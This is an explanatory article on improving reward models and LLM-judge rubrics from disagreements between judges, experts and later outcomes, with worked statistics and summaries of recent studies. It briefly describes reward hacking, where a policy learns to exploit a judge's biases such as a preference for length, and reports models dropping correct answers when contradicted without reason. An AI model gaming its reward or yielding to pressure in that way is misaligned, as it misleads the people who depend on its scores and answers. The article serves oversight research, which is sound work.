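# Revising reward models and oversight rubrics from disagreement data

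## Reward models, rubrics and the record of disagreements

AI developers usually use reward models and rubrics to judge more outputs than people could read. A reward model learns from human comparisons to score responses or actions. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a language model, called the judge, applies to give a verdict or a score. Developers use both in training, to steer another model (the policy) towards higher-scoring outputs, and in oversight, to flag outputs judged bad for a person to review. Both produce some wrong judgements. Developers discover some of these when an expert reads the same output and disagrees, and others when later events contradict the verdict, such as when a user has to correct an answer that passed or a rejected code change turns out to work. They can use these disagreements to correct the reward model or rubric.

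### What a reward model computes

The training data for a reward model are pairs of responses to the same prompt, each with a note of which response a person preferred. To turn such choices into scores developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats as the standard form. It assumes that every response has a hidden strength r, and that the chance of a person choosing A over B depends only on the gap between the two strengths:

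P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the gap is 1 and the model gives A a 73% chance of winning the comparison.

Training raises the probability that the model gives to the choices people made. The penalty for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If the model scores A above B by 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the person chose A and 1.31 when the person chose B. With a gap of 3, the model would put 95% on A, and the penalty if the person chose B would be 3.05. A pair that the model gets confidently wrong therefore changes the model more than a pair it was unsure about, which is one reason to look for disagreements.

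The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. An expert who calls a response with a score of 7 poor therefore doesn't contradict the reward model, but an expert who prefers a response with a score of 5 does. The formula also makes an assumption about how people choose, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) warns that real preferences may not fit it. If most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce those preferences, and the reward model will contradict some raters' choices however many comparisons it is trained on.

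### Rubrics and judges

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, with no explanation. A rubric puts the grounds for a score in writing. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of criteria, explicit in natural language, that divides into independent units which different evaluators can check with the same result. The paper distinguishes holistic rubrics, which give one overall judgement, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. Atomic rubrics are the easiest to repair because each criterion, or clause, can be right or wrong by itself.

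Training needs a single score for each response. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines it as the sum of each clause's score times its weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides that sum by the total weight, so that scores are comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. It gives an essential clause a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. If a rubric has one clause of each kind, a response that meets all but the important one earns 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65.

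Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole list and asking for a single grade from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than the fixed weights. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the resulting policy scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one whose judge graded without a rubric. But a single grade is less useful for repairing the rubric later, because without a verdict on each clause, one can't trace an error to a particular clause.

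The method is cheap enough for wide use. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run on prompts with about seven expert-written yes-or-no criteria each. Using the judge for 50 training steps cost roughly $12. The number of responses with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. A check with a second judge also suggested an improvement but was inconclusive, so part of the gain may be specific to how the first judge scores responses.

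*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalises that worry simply, by modelling the judge's score as the true reward plus a bias plus noise. The noise largely cancels over many samples, but the bias remains. If the judge favours long answers, the policy learns to write them, and the score can climb while real quality falls, which is over-optimisation. In oversight, a judge's mistake misleads its reader one case at a time, whereas training rewards the policy for finding the mistake and repeating it.

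### What to write down for each disagreement

Take an invented case, an assistant that answers questions about medicines. A judge passes an answer only if it meets all five clauses of a rubric:

1. Any dose in the answer lies within the range on the medicine's official leaflet.
2. The answer mentions every serious interaction with the medicines and conditions that the user has named.
3. The answer includes the leaflet's warnings for groups at special risk, such as pregnant women.
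4. The answer tells the user to speak to a doctor or pharmacist.
5. The answer deals with the question that the user asked.

In a disagreement case, the judge's verdict conflicts with an expert label or with a logged outcome (what happened after the verdict). A full record of such a case might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | An adult who names no other medicines or conditions asks whether to take ibuprofen with food |
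| Output | Full text of the answer: yes, food is fine; usual dose; leaflet warnings |
| Verdict | Fail |
| Clause verdicts | 1, 2, 3 and 5 met; 4 not met |
| Judge | Model, version, prompt and settings |
| Expert label and reason | Pass: a routine question with no warning signs needs no referral |
| Later outcome | No correction or complaint within 30 days |
| Version of the criteria | Rubric 1 |

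For a reward model the two scores and the human preference take the place of the verdict, the clause verdicts and the expert label.

A record containing only "judge fail, expert pass" would take less space to store, but it would omit most of the information needed for a repair. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example. Twelve of fourteen AI systems fixed a software bug with the same effective change, and four of them changed nothing else. The judge gave three of these four patches a score of 0.76 and the fourth 0.24. Someone who saw only the total scores would look for a defect in the fourth patch. The clause verdicts show that the judge rated the same change differently, so the judging needs repair.

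The record should also identify the judge, because a team that changes its judge but keeps its rubric may see disagreements appear or disappear. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained one small language model with five different judges on medical and science questions, and the results varied substantially with the choice of judge alone.

Experts should give their label before they see the judge's verdict, or they may follow it. In *Fig* (2026), a project that uses rubric judges to check the behaviour of AI agents in games, reviewers saw the criteria but not the judges' predictions. Even so, a second reviewer working independently on 20 of the 59 cases agreed with the first on only 17. Two of the 59 cases had faulty set-ups, and one of the judges gave no usable answer on 8 of the remaining 57. The record should therefore include "unusable case" and "no verdict"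 as options beside pass and fail.

The expert's reason shows whether a clause is bad or the judge misread it. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) lists each error with the judge model, the correct label, the judge's prediction, the type of clause and a short description. In one entry, the judge, Claude Opus 4.7, marked a clause about code filters as violated because the answer never called the filter a necessary safeguard. The description shows that the judge asked for too much, but the two labels alone would be equally consistent with the clause asking for too much.

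*APTER* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a method for training models on rubrics derived from experts' criteria. An expert reviewing a score first decides whether the rubric clause can sensibly apply to the response. If the clause is at fault, the expert records a change to it rather than only overwriting the score. Every source criterion keeps a permanent identifier, and the criteria stay fixed within a training run, with approved changes made between runs. Without some form of version tracking, verdicts from March and June may seem to contradict each other when the judge was applying different rules.

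### Repairing or starting again

One reason for a team to repair its existing criteria, rather than learn new ones from the disagreement labels, is that repair may need less human feedback. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, argue that a hand-written reward function may be badly wrong in its effects and yet need correcting in only a few situations. On their benchmarks, which are sequential decision tasks rather than conversations, repair took substantially fewer human comparisons than learning a reward function from scratch. They say this saving depends on the correction being simpler than the whole reward function.

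Old criteria also hold knowledge that fresh labels may lack. Physicians built the medical framework in *APTER*, which has 50 criteria. Several hundred labelled answers might include no question at all about some rare drug interaction, whereas clause 2 of the invented rubric covers it anyway. And people can review a repair. A pharmacist can read a new wording of clause 4 and object to it; nobody can read a new set of reward-model weights in that way. (Repairs to a reward model share this drawback, though a small correction at least narrows what there is to test.)

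Editing a rubric does not help when its criteria take the wrong form. Gunjal and colleagues applied one fixed list of general clauses, such as "response is concise", to every prompt. The list did worse than prompt-specific rubrics because it missed what each question required, and rewording "concise" would not have supplied those requirements. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) lists the common faults of generated rubrics: gaps in coverage, clauses that mix several dimensions, clauses that reward the wrong direction, and duplicates. Editing can fix one or two of these faults, but if most clauses have one, or the task itself has changed, it makes more sense to write a new rubric.

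### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose that experts have labelled 400 of the medicine assistant's answers. These invented counts compare their labels with the judge's verdicts:

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 304 | 16 | 320 |
| Judge fails | 44 | 36 | 80 |
| Total | 348 | 52 | 400 |

The two sides agree on 340 of the 400 answers (85%) and disagree on 60 (15%). A judge that passed every answer without reading it would agree with the experts more often, on 348 answers (87%).

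Chance-corrected agreement deals with this by asking how far agreement exceeds what the frequencies of the verdicts alone would produce. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, give the usual formula:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Versions of the measure differ in how they calculate expected agreement. Scott's pi pools both sides' verdicts. Here 320 + 348 = 668 of the 800 verdicts are passes, a share of 0.835, and the other 0.165 are fails. Two parties drawing at random from that pool would agree with probability 0.835² + 0.165² = 0.724. Pi is then (0.85 − 0.724) / (1 − 0.724), or about 0.46. For the judge that passes everything, pi is slightly below zero.

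Cohen's kappa uses each side's own frequencies and also gives 0.46 here. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to several raters and missing labels. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) switched from kappa to pi because of known theoretical problems with kappa. They had language models mark answers to trivia questions. One judge, Llama-3 8B, agreed with people well over 80% of the time but had a pi of only 0.59. Some judges with more than 90% raw agreement still gave a model an overall score that differed from the human score by more than 10 points.

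Judges with nearly the same raw agreement can differ considerably once chance agreement is taken into account. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable AI behaviour, reports 86.7% agreement between its judge and human annotators, close to the invented judge's 85%, but a kappa of 0.71. In *Ask or Answer* (2026), a study of replies to health misinformation, exact agreement was only 73%, but pi was 0.55, above the invented judge's 0.46. The judge in that study graded on a scale with several steps, where chance matches are rarer. It is useful to compare a judge's agreement with how well people agree with each other on the same task. Kappa was 0.76 among the annotators of *EUDAIMONIA* and 0.80 among those of Han and colleagues. Correlation is not a substitute for kappa. In an illustration by Han and colleagues, a judge that marks everything 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95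 with human scores but a kappa of 0.45.

Another weakness of pi is that it counts both kinds of mistake equally. The invented judge failed 44 answers that experts found acceptable, and it passed 16 of the 52 that they found unacceptable, nearly a third. In advice about medicines, wrongly failing an answer is mainly an inconvenience, while wrongly passing one can hurt people.

### Three sets of cases

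Before anyone revises a clause, the 400 cases are split into three sets. The revision set has 200 cases, including 30 disagreements, and the people or models writing a change may read all 200 as closely as they like. The selection set has 100 cases, including 15 disagreements, and is used to choose among candidate changes. The test set has the remaining 100 cases, also including 15 disagreements, and is used only once, to measure the chosen change.

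The selection set needs to be separate from the test set because when ten candidates are compared on 100 cases, some of the winner's lead will come from luck. Researchers do not always keep the two sets separate. Wang and colleagues chose among saved versions of their medical models using 500 HealthBench questions, then reported results on all 5,000, including those 500. The overlap can explain little of their 15- to 18-point gains on that benchmark. But in a test set of 100 cases with 15 disagreements, settling five would raise agreement from 85% to 90%, so a few reused cases could account for the whole improvement.

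## Collecting disagreements and sorting them by cause

Experts labelled all 400 answers in the invented set, which revealed the 60 disagreements. A team whose assistant gives thousands of answers a day has to choose which ones an expert reads. Choosing at random is simple and gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate, but it is slow. If 15% of answers have disagreements, an expert reads six or seven answers on average to find one.

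Reviewing the cases where the judge is most likely to be wrong finds disagreements faster. In the invented data, the experts overruled 44 of the judge's 80 fails (55%) but only 16 of its 320 passes (5%). A team that reviewed only fails would find eleven times as many disagreements per answer read as one that reviewed only passes, but it would miss all 16 bad answers that the judge passed. The team therefore has reason to pick some cases by how much harm a mistake would do. For the medicine assistant, these might be all answers about pregnancy or children's doses, whatever the verdict.

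Teams can also review answers on which the judge has low confidence, for instance those where its verdicts differ across repeated runs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method in EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. EvalGen estimates how likely each output is to be bad and uses the estimates to choose which one the developer grades next. But a judge can be wrong with full confidence. If it always misreads clause 4 in the same way, its verdicts never differ, and low-confidence sampling misses these errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* found that taking a majority over repeated runs helped up to about three to five votes and very little after that, because extra votes can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

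A team can mix these methods and still estimate the overall error rate, as long as it knows each case's chance of selection. Suppose it reviews all 80 fails and a random quarter of the 320 passes, 160 answers in total. It should find 44 disagreements among the fails and about 4 among the passes. Each reviewed pass represents four passes, so the estimate is 44 + (4 × 4) = 60 disagreements in 400 answers, which matches the true count. Reviewing 160 answers at random would find only about 24 disagreements, instead of 48.

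The team also needs to keep the cases on which the judge and experts agree, because any damage from a revision will show up there. In a pool made only of disagreements, the judge's agreement with the experts starts at zero, so no revision can lower it. For example, the revision set has 200 cases, 30 of which are disagreements. A new rubric that reversed every verdict would agree with the experts on all 30 but disagree with them on the other 170.

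### Tracing a disagreement to its cause

In the APTER method, Wang and colleagues start from general criteria, such as the accuracy of medicines and doses, and language models turn the relevant ones into specific clauses for each question. A bad score can therefore come from the general criterion, the clause written from it, the judge's reading of the clause or the answer itself. The expert works through these possibilities in order:

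1. Does the clause apply to this answer, and does it require the right thing? If not, the expert changes the clause, its weight or the criterion behind it, or removes the criterion.
2. If the clause is sound, what score does the answer deserve? If the expert's score matches the judge's, the expert confirms it, and a low score is then a real failure of the policy. If the scores differ, the expert overrides the judge and leaves the clause alone.

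Wang and colleagues illustrate the outcomes with four maths problems designed for the purpose, so the examples show how the procedure works but not how often each fault occurs. In one, an $80 jacket is discounted by 25% and then taxed at 8%. The model adds $8 of tax instead of 8% of $60 and answers $68 rather than $64.80. The judge and the expert both give it 0, so the fault is the model's. In another, the model correctly solves 2(x − 3) = 10 by dividing both sides by 2. The judge takes off half the marks because the model didn't expand the bracket, but the clause calls that step optional, so the expert corrects only the score.

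The other two problems have faulty grading standards. In one, a model is asked to prove that n is even whenever n² is even, but only checks 2, 4 and 6. The judge correctly applies the clauses, which require only some examples and a correct conclusion, and gives full marks. The expert gives 0 and rewrites the clauses to require a proof for every integer. In the other, a recipe problem, a correct answer loses marks because a criterion requires at least three calculation steps. The expert changes the criterion to require enough working for a reader to check the reasoning. If the expert had left it unchanged, the same fault could have spread to clauses for other questions.

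The judge and the experts agree about the jacket problem, but a team still needs to separate such cases because the remedy is to train the policy. In the invented data, these are the 36 answers that both the judge and the experts marked as failing. APTER partly automates the training. It counts failures by criterion, and when answers keep failing the same one, it pauses the usual training and trains the model on answers verified to meet it. This raised the score on 500 HealthBench questions from 50.5 to 53.5, though each figure comes from a single training run. A badly written criterion would also produce a high failure rate, and the extra training would then teach the model to follow a bad rule. Experts therefore need to check the criterion before anyone trains on its failures.

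Language models often seem to write faulty clauses. APTER uses one model to audit the generated clauses and another to fix them, and on 5,000 maths questions only 7% of the sets needed no changes. The auditor recorded 5,424 cases of overlap, 1,439 of clauses that rewarded surface features such as length, and 456 of unclear boundaries. However, the auditor was prompted to act as a strict examiner, so an expert might not have flagged some of these.

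The medicine rubric has only one level because the same five clauses apply to every question. A defect in a clause and a defect in its source criterion therefore belong to the same category, a flawed clause.

### Clear clauses that judges misapply

RuVerBench, the benchmark in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, measures how often judges misapply clear clauses. It uses human-written clauses for research reports and coding sessions, after about 6% were removed as ambiguous or impossible to check. People labelled 2,458 pairs of an output and a clause, and 18 language models judged the same pairs. Each judge is scored by balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on clauses the output meets and clauses it breaks, so a judge that guesses scores 50%.

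Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest on research reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored highest on coding sessions, at 89.4%. The coding records were about seven times as long as the reports. If met and broken clauses count equally, these judges get about one check in 19 wrong on reports and one in 9 on coding.

Such errors add up across a rubric. Suppose the medicine judge checks each clause with 95% accuracy and its errors are independent. An answer that meets all five clauses passes only if all five checks are correct, and the probability of that is 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77. The judge would fail almost a quarter of acceptable answers even if every clause were perfect. It would pass only about 4% of answers that break exactly one clause (0.05 × 0.95⁴). So a large number of wrongly failed answers is weak evidence that the clauses are too strict.

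Judges in RuVerBench mostly erred by accepting partial evidence as if it met the whole clause or by adding requirements that the clause did not contain. GPT-5.4 did both. It often treated optional steps as compulsory in coding sessions but accepted near-matches in research reports. Three of the strongest judges shared about a fifth of their errors or less, which suggests that most errors depended more on the judge than on the clause.

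The remedy is to change how the judge works. A prompt that required the clause to be satisfied explicitly and completely raised the coding score of one judge, Qwen3.5-27B, by 11.8 points but lowered that of another, Kimi K2.6, by 9.2, so a team needs to test any new prompt on its own judge. Checking clauses separately was safer, because every judge tested lost accuracy on coding when one call contained four or five clauses, often by ten points or more.

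### Wrong expert labels

People also made mistakes on these clauses. Two groups independently labelled every pair in RuVerBench and agreed on 90.4% of them. The benchmark's creators settled the rest by going back to the evidence. Against the final labels, people averaged 94.5% on research reports and 90.5% on coding sessions, about the same as the best judges. These figures probably overstate how well people did, because their own labels became final whenever the two groups agreed.

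When two equally accurate parties give opposite yes-or-no verdicts, each is right about half the time, so a disagreement between a strong judge and a single annotator is weak evidence of which one is wrong. The team should ask another expert to review the answer and the clause, without revealing which verdict came from the judge. It should also recheck a random sample of the cases where the judge and annotator agreed. If it rechecks only the disputes, every corrected label improves the judge's figures, while mistakes the judge and annotator share stay hidden.

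### Criteria that change during grading

Some labels look wrong because the expert's standards have changed since the labeling. Shankar and colleagues introduced the term "criteria drift" for this in their study of EvalGen. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs also helps them work out their criteria.

The study's nine participants were recruited through Twitter, and all had built products or company systems with language models. Each had up to 40 minutes to create a set of automatic checks while thinking aloud. The standard task was to check a model that picked out up to three well-known people, places or other entities from each of 100 tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria, wrote candidate checks for each one and kept those that best matched the participant's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades.

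While grading, participants redefined their criteria and added new ones, and several wanted to change earlier grades. Two of the nine graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, and one of them found rules that the prompt didn't contain. A participant who had chosen criteria first said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting. When asked whether the finished checks matched their grades, participants gave ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4. A study of nine volunteers in one short session can show that criteria drift happens, but not how common or how large it is.

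When sorting disagreements, it helps to check when the expert gave the label. If an expert failed an answer in the first hour but would pass a similar one now, the team should ask the expert to label the earlier answer again. If the expert can explain what changed, the explanation may belong in the rubric.

It is less clear whether such changes are improvements. An expert who reads more outputs may learn of a real requirement or may overfit to whatever those outputs happened to contain. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay users to write criteria for three tasks in a field they knew. The participants wrote their first criteria from the prompt alone, then revised or added to them after reading three model outputs. Five language models did the same.

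Some of the later criteria look like learning. After an output recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling for weight loss, a dietitian added a criterion against both. The same dietitian had a criterion against ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, so the addition extended an existing principle. (Then again, a growing list of banned diets is also what overfitting would look like, since the next output may recommend a diet that isn't on it.)

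Other added criteria followed the outputs more closely. One output opened by telling the user that a product was a poor choice, and an expert then wrote that answers should say right away whether a product is ideal. The experts wrote no criteria about visual layout before reading the outputs, but afterwards they wrote an average of 1.4 each in nutrition and 1.8 in maths. The criteria of experts, lay users and language models became more alike after they had all read the same outputs.

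This experiment can't separate learning from overfitting, because nobody tested the new criteria on unseen outputs. A team with a selection set can run that test. It can also ask its experts to write down their criteria before seeing any outputs, which makes later changes easier to spot.

### Experts who still disagree

Sometimes experts read the same answer, understand each other's reasons and still disagree. Suppose a man asks about his own painkillers and the answer leaves out the leaflet's warning for pregnant women. Some pharmacists would fail it under clause 3, because people share medicines and pass on advice. Others think irrelevant warnings make the important ones easier to miss. Neither side has made a mistake, and no wording of clause 3 will satisfy both.

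A majority vote produces the single label that most training methods need, but on a question like this one, that label depends heavily on who sits on the panel. If 60% of pharmacists would require the warning, a random panel of three votes against it 35% of the time, and a panel of five does so 32% of the time. Two similar answers could then receive opposite labels, and a judge that treated them consistently would be marked wrong on one.

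Separate criteria work better when the disagreement follows a real difference between groups. Szymanski and colleagues found that experts mostly wrote criteria about professional knowledge, such as limits on added sugar, while lay users cared more about layout and plain language. The groups' criteria sometimes conflicted. One teacher wanted the answer to tell a student what the error was, whereas a lay participant wanted it to guide the student to the right answer before showing the error. The participants never discussed their criteria with each other, so some of these differences might have disappeared if they had. Still, a team could reasonably use one rubric for an assistant that serves hospital staff and another for one that serves the public.

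If members of the same group disagree, the team can record the range of views, for example that three of five pharmacists would require the warning. The team can train a reward model on that proportion, with 60% as the target instead of yes or no. In oversight, the judge can mark the case as contested and pass it to a person. The disadvantage is that somebody still has to decide what the assistant should do.

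For the medicine assistant, recording the range is the best default because it loses no information. The team can still take a majority vote when it needs one rule, but it should keep the vote count next to the label so that nobody mistakes a split for a consensus.

### Sorting the 30 disagreements

The team now applies this diagnosis to the 30 disagreements in its revision set.

| Cause | Cases | Example | Remedy |
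|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong expert label | 8 | The expert missed a medicine that the user named early in a long message, and passed an answer that ignored it | Correct the label |
| Clear clause misapplied | 9 | The judge compared a daily total with the leaflet's limit for a single dose | Change the judge's prompt or set-up |
| Flawed clause | 10 | Clause 4 failed a sound answer to a routine question because it did not refer the user to a pharmacist | Reword the clause |
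| Lasting difference | 3 | Pharmacists differ over irrelevant pregnancy warnings | Record the range of views |

Only 10 of the 30 cases justify new wording. If the team fitted the rubric to all 30, it would write the experts' oversights into the clauses, add qualifications to clauses that were already clear, and take sides in three disputes without noticing. The extra words could then cause misreadings on answers the judge currently gets right.

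### When yielding to objections lowers accuracy

A team with little time might skip the diagnosis and change every verdict to which someone objects. Whether this helps depends on how accurate the verdicts were to begin with. Let a be the share of verdicts that are correct, h the share of correct verdicts that the team overturns, and b the share of wrong verdicts that it mends. Accuracy falls by a × h and rises by (1 − a) × b, so yielding helps only if

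b / h > a / (1 − a)

When 90% of verdicts are correct, the right-hand side is 9. The team must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong verdict as a correct one, because there are nine times as many correct verdicts.

If we exclude the three lasting differences in the revision set and assume that the judge and experts are right whenever they agree, the judge is right on 178 of the remaining 197 cases and wrong on 19. The break-even ratio is therefore 178 / 19, or about 9.4. The experts objected to all 19 wrong verdicts and to 8 of the 178 correct ones (4.5%), so they were about 22 times as likely to object to a wrong verdict as to a correct one. Yielding to them would fix 19 verdicts and spoil 8, a net gain of 11. If the objections came instead from users who complained about 60% of the wrong verdicts and 15% of the correct ones, the ratio would be only 4, and yielding would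 fix about 11 verdicts and spoil about 27.

Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, derived this condition and tested language models against it. They gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt of evidence meant to settle the answer. After a model answered, they told it, without giving a reason, that another assistant specialised in the field had given the opposite answer. All five models became less accurate, with losses from 1.9 percentage points for Mistral-7B to 16.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.

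GPT-4o-mini, for example, began with 87% of its answers correct, so its break-even ratio was 6.7, but it was only 1.7 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a correct one. It corrected 73 wrong answers and changed 292 correct answers to wrong ones, which lowered its accuracy by 11 percentage points. Tang and Lin also tested four newer models on a smaller set of 250 questions, and only Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded its break-even ratio. It rarely changed its answers, correcting four and making three wrong.

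The objector in the experiment was an AI assistant with a label, and it contradicted every answer, right or wrong, so its objections carried no information. Real human experts object more often when something is wrong, so these losses don't measure the harm of listening to them. The results are more relevant to a team that feeds objections back to its judge and asks it to reconsider, since a judge that changes its verdict in response to contradiction alone will abandon correct verdicts.

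In a smaller test, telling three of the models to change an answer only if the evidence supported the change cut the number of correct answers they changed to wrong ones from 171 to 76. The number of wrong answers they corrected rose from 39 to 45. The instruction helped less when the objector gave an argument. When the argument was for a wrong answer, Claude Sonnet 4 switched to that answer in 20.2% of cases with the instruction, compared with 24.7% without it.

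## Whether disagreement among AI judges can replace human labels

Expert labels are slow and expensive to collect. A team could try to replace them by running several AI judges on the same answers and looking for clauses the judges disagree on, since disagreement may mean that the wording allows two readings. Suppose an answer about ibuprofen ends with "your pharmacist can explain the leaflet". Some judges might count this as telling the user to speak to a pharmacist, which clause 4 requires, and others might not. The team could then reword the clause without asking an expert. Judges are cheap enough for this. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) made 129,770 requests to judges for $236.69.

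Comparing AI judges with each other can reveal an unclear rubric clause, but not a clear one with the wrong requirement. The experts faulted clause 4, for example, for requiring a referral even on routine questions. Every judge that reads the clause correctly will fail sound answers that lack a referral, so the judges will agree on the wrong verdict.

### Errors that judges share

Agreement between judges is strong evidence of accuracy only if they make their mistakes independently. To measure this, researchers mark each judge's verdicts as right or wrong and calculate how strongly the errors of each pair of judges correlate. If the average correlation is ρ, then n judges provide about as much evidence as this number of independent ones:

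n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

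All nine judges gave the same label on 319 questions, and 29 of those labels (9%) were wrong. A team that reviewed only the questions on which the judges disagreed would miss these errors. Some of the 29 may be debatable, because the label counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed.

More accurate AI judges can have more correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent votes. Five smaller open-weight models averaged 66%, with a correlation of 0.20. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find the mistakes that judges share.

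A panel with a low effective number of votes can still be useful. The majority vote of the three strong judges was right on 93% of the pairs. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels e-commerce data with language models, 21 judge set-ups had an effective number of only 2.6, yet the panel beat each of its members. In Kohli's tests, however, the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. The amount of overlap in judges' errors also varies by task, and the strongest judges on RuVerBench shared few of their errors.

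For a team revising a rubric, it matters more whether judges that agree with each other also agree with people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna et al., 2026) compared five judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation in scores between two judges, between two people, and between a judge and a person.

| Rubric | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person |
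|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality (checkable requirements) | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two rubrics, which Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but they agreed much less with people. Averaging more judges helped only up to a point, and extrapolating from the results suggests that even an unlimited panel would match the human raters less well than another person would. On task quality, a panel of two judges was enough to match the raters better than another person would. However, task quality was the only checkable rubric, and the gap between judge-judge and judge-person agreement ranged from large in Bengali to almost nothing in Telugu. If the pattern holds for the medicine assistant, agreement between judges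 should be more trustworthy on clause 1, where they can compare a dose with the leaflet, than on clause 5, where they must decide whether an answer addresses the question.

Judges may agree because they respond to the same surface features. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) describes an investment pitch for a private school-tutoring company in China. Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3 out of 10 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9, both praising its professional presentation. Neither accounted for China's 2021 ban on this kind of business. When the judges had to write down relevant knowledge before scoring, Claude lowered its score to 6.5 because of the ban while Gemini stayed at 9.9, so agreement fell even though Claude's judgement had improved.

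Song and colleagues also found that agreement depends heavily on the form of the rubric. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the correlation between their scores was only about 0.24. Giving them the same headings, with no further content, restored 62% of the total agreement. Revising a rubric can therefore increase agreement among judges without adding any information about quality.

### Rewriting the clauses on which judges split

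Han and Kim tested whether a model could repair rubrics using only disagreements between judges. They used three datasets that already had human ratings:

- SummEval has news summaries that experts rated on four qualities, such as coherence.
- HealthBench has physicians' verdicts on whether replies meet its criteria.
- USR Topical-Chat has conversational replies that people rated on six qualities.

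They set aside a fifth of the articles and conversations for writing the revisions and used the rest for evaluation. Claude Opus 5.5 acted as editor and split the SummEval and USR rubrics into single criteria. Together with HealthBench's 34 existing categories, this gave 75 sub-criteria.

Five judges, three Claude models and two small models from OpenAI and Google, then gave a verdict and a short reason on each sub-criterion for the items set aside. Han and Kim ranked the sub-criteria by how often pairs of judges disagreed. Five judges form ten pairs, so a 3–2 split counts as six disagreements and a 4–1 split as four. For each quality being rated, they selected up to five of the most disputed sub-criteria, but never more than half. This produced 23 clauses across the three datasets. The editor rewrote each clause once, after seeing the disputed items and the judges' reasons. Where possible,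 it also received examples that all five judges had passed or failed, and these went into the new clause.

Rewriting the selected clauses might raise agreement even if the choice of clauses didn't matter, because almost any edit that adds examples or context might help. To control for this, Han and Kim made a second version of the rubrics. They randomly drew 23 clauses from those they had not selected, with the same number for each quality as in the selected set, and had the same editor rewrite them with the same instructions. They fixed their hypotheses, measures and tests in a version-controlled file before the evaluation, but didn't use an outside registry. They would count a change in agreement between judges as an effect only if Krippendorff's alpha moved by at least 0.05 and the 95% interval excluded zero.

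The table shows the nine main comparisons, with 95% intervals in brackets. Agreement with people is a rank correlation for SummEval and USR. For HealthBench, it is an F1 score, which balances missed and false verdicts.

| Dataset | Alpha: contested clauses rewritten, minus original | Alpha: contested minus control clauses rewritten | Agreement with people: contested clauses rewritten, minus original |
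|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | 0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | 0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | 0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | 0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | 0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, rewriting the contested clauses clearly made the judges agree more with each other, but it didn't detectably bring them closer to the experts. Results on the other two datasets met none of the criteria for an effect. Agreement with physicians fell on HealthBench, but the fall was not significant after correcting for nine comparisons.

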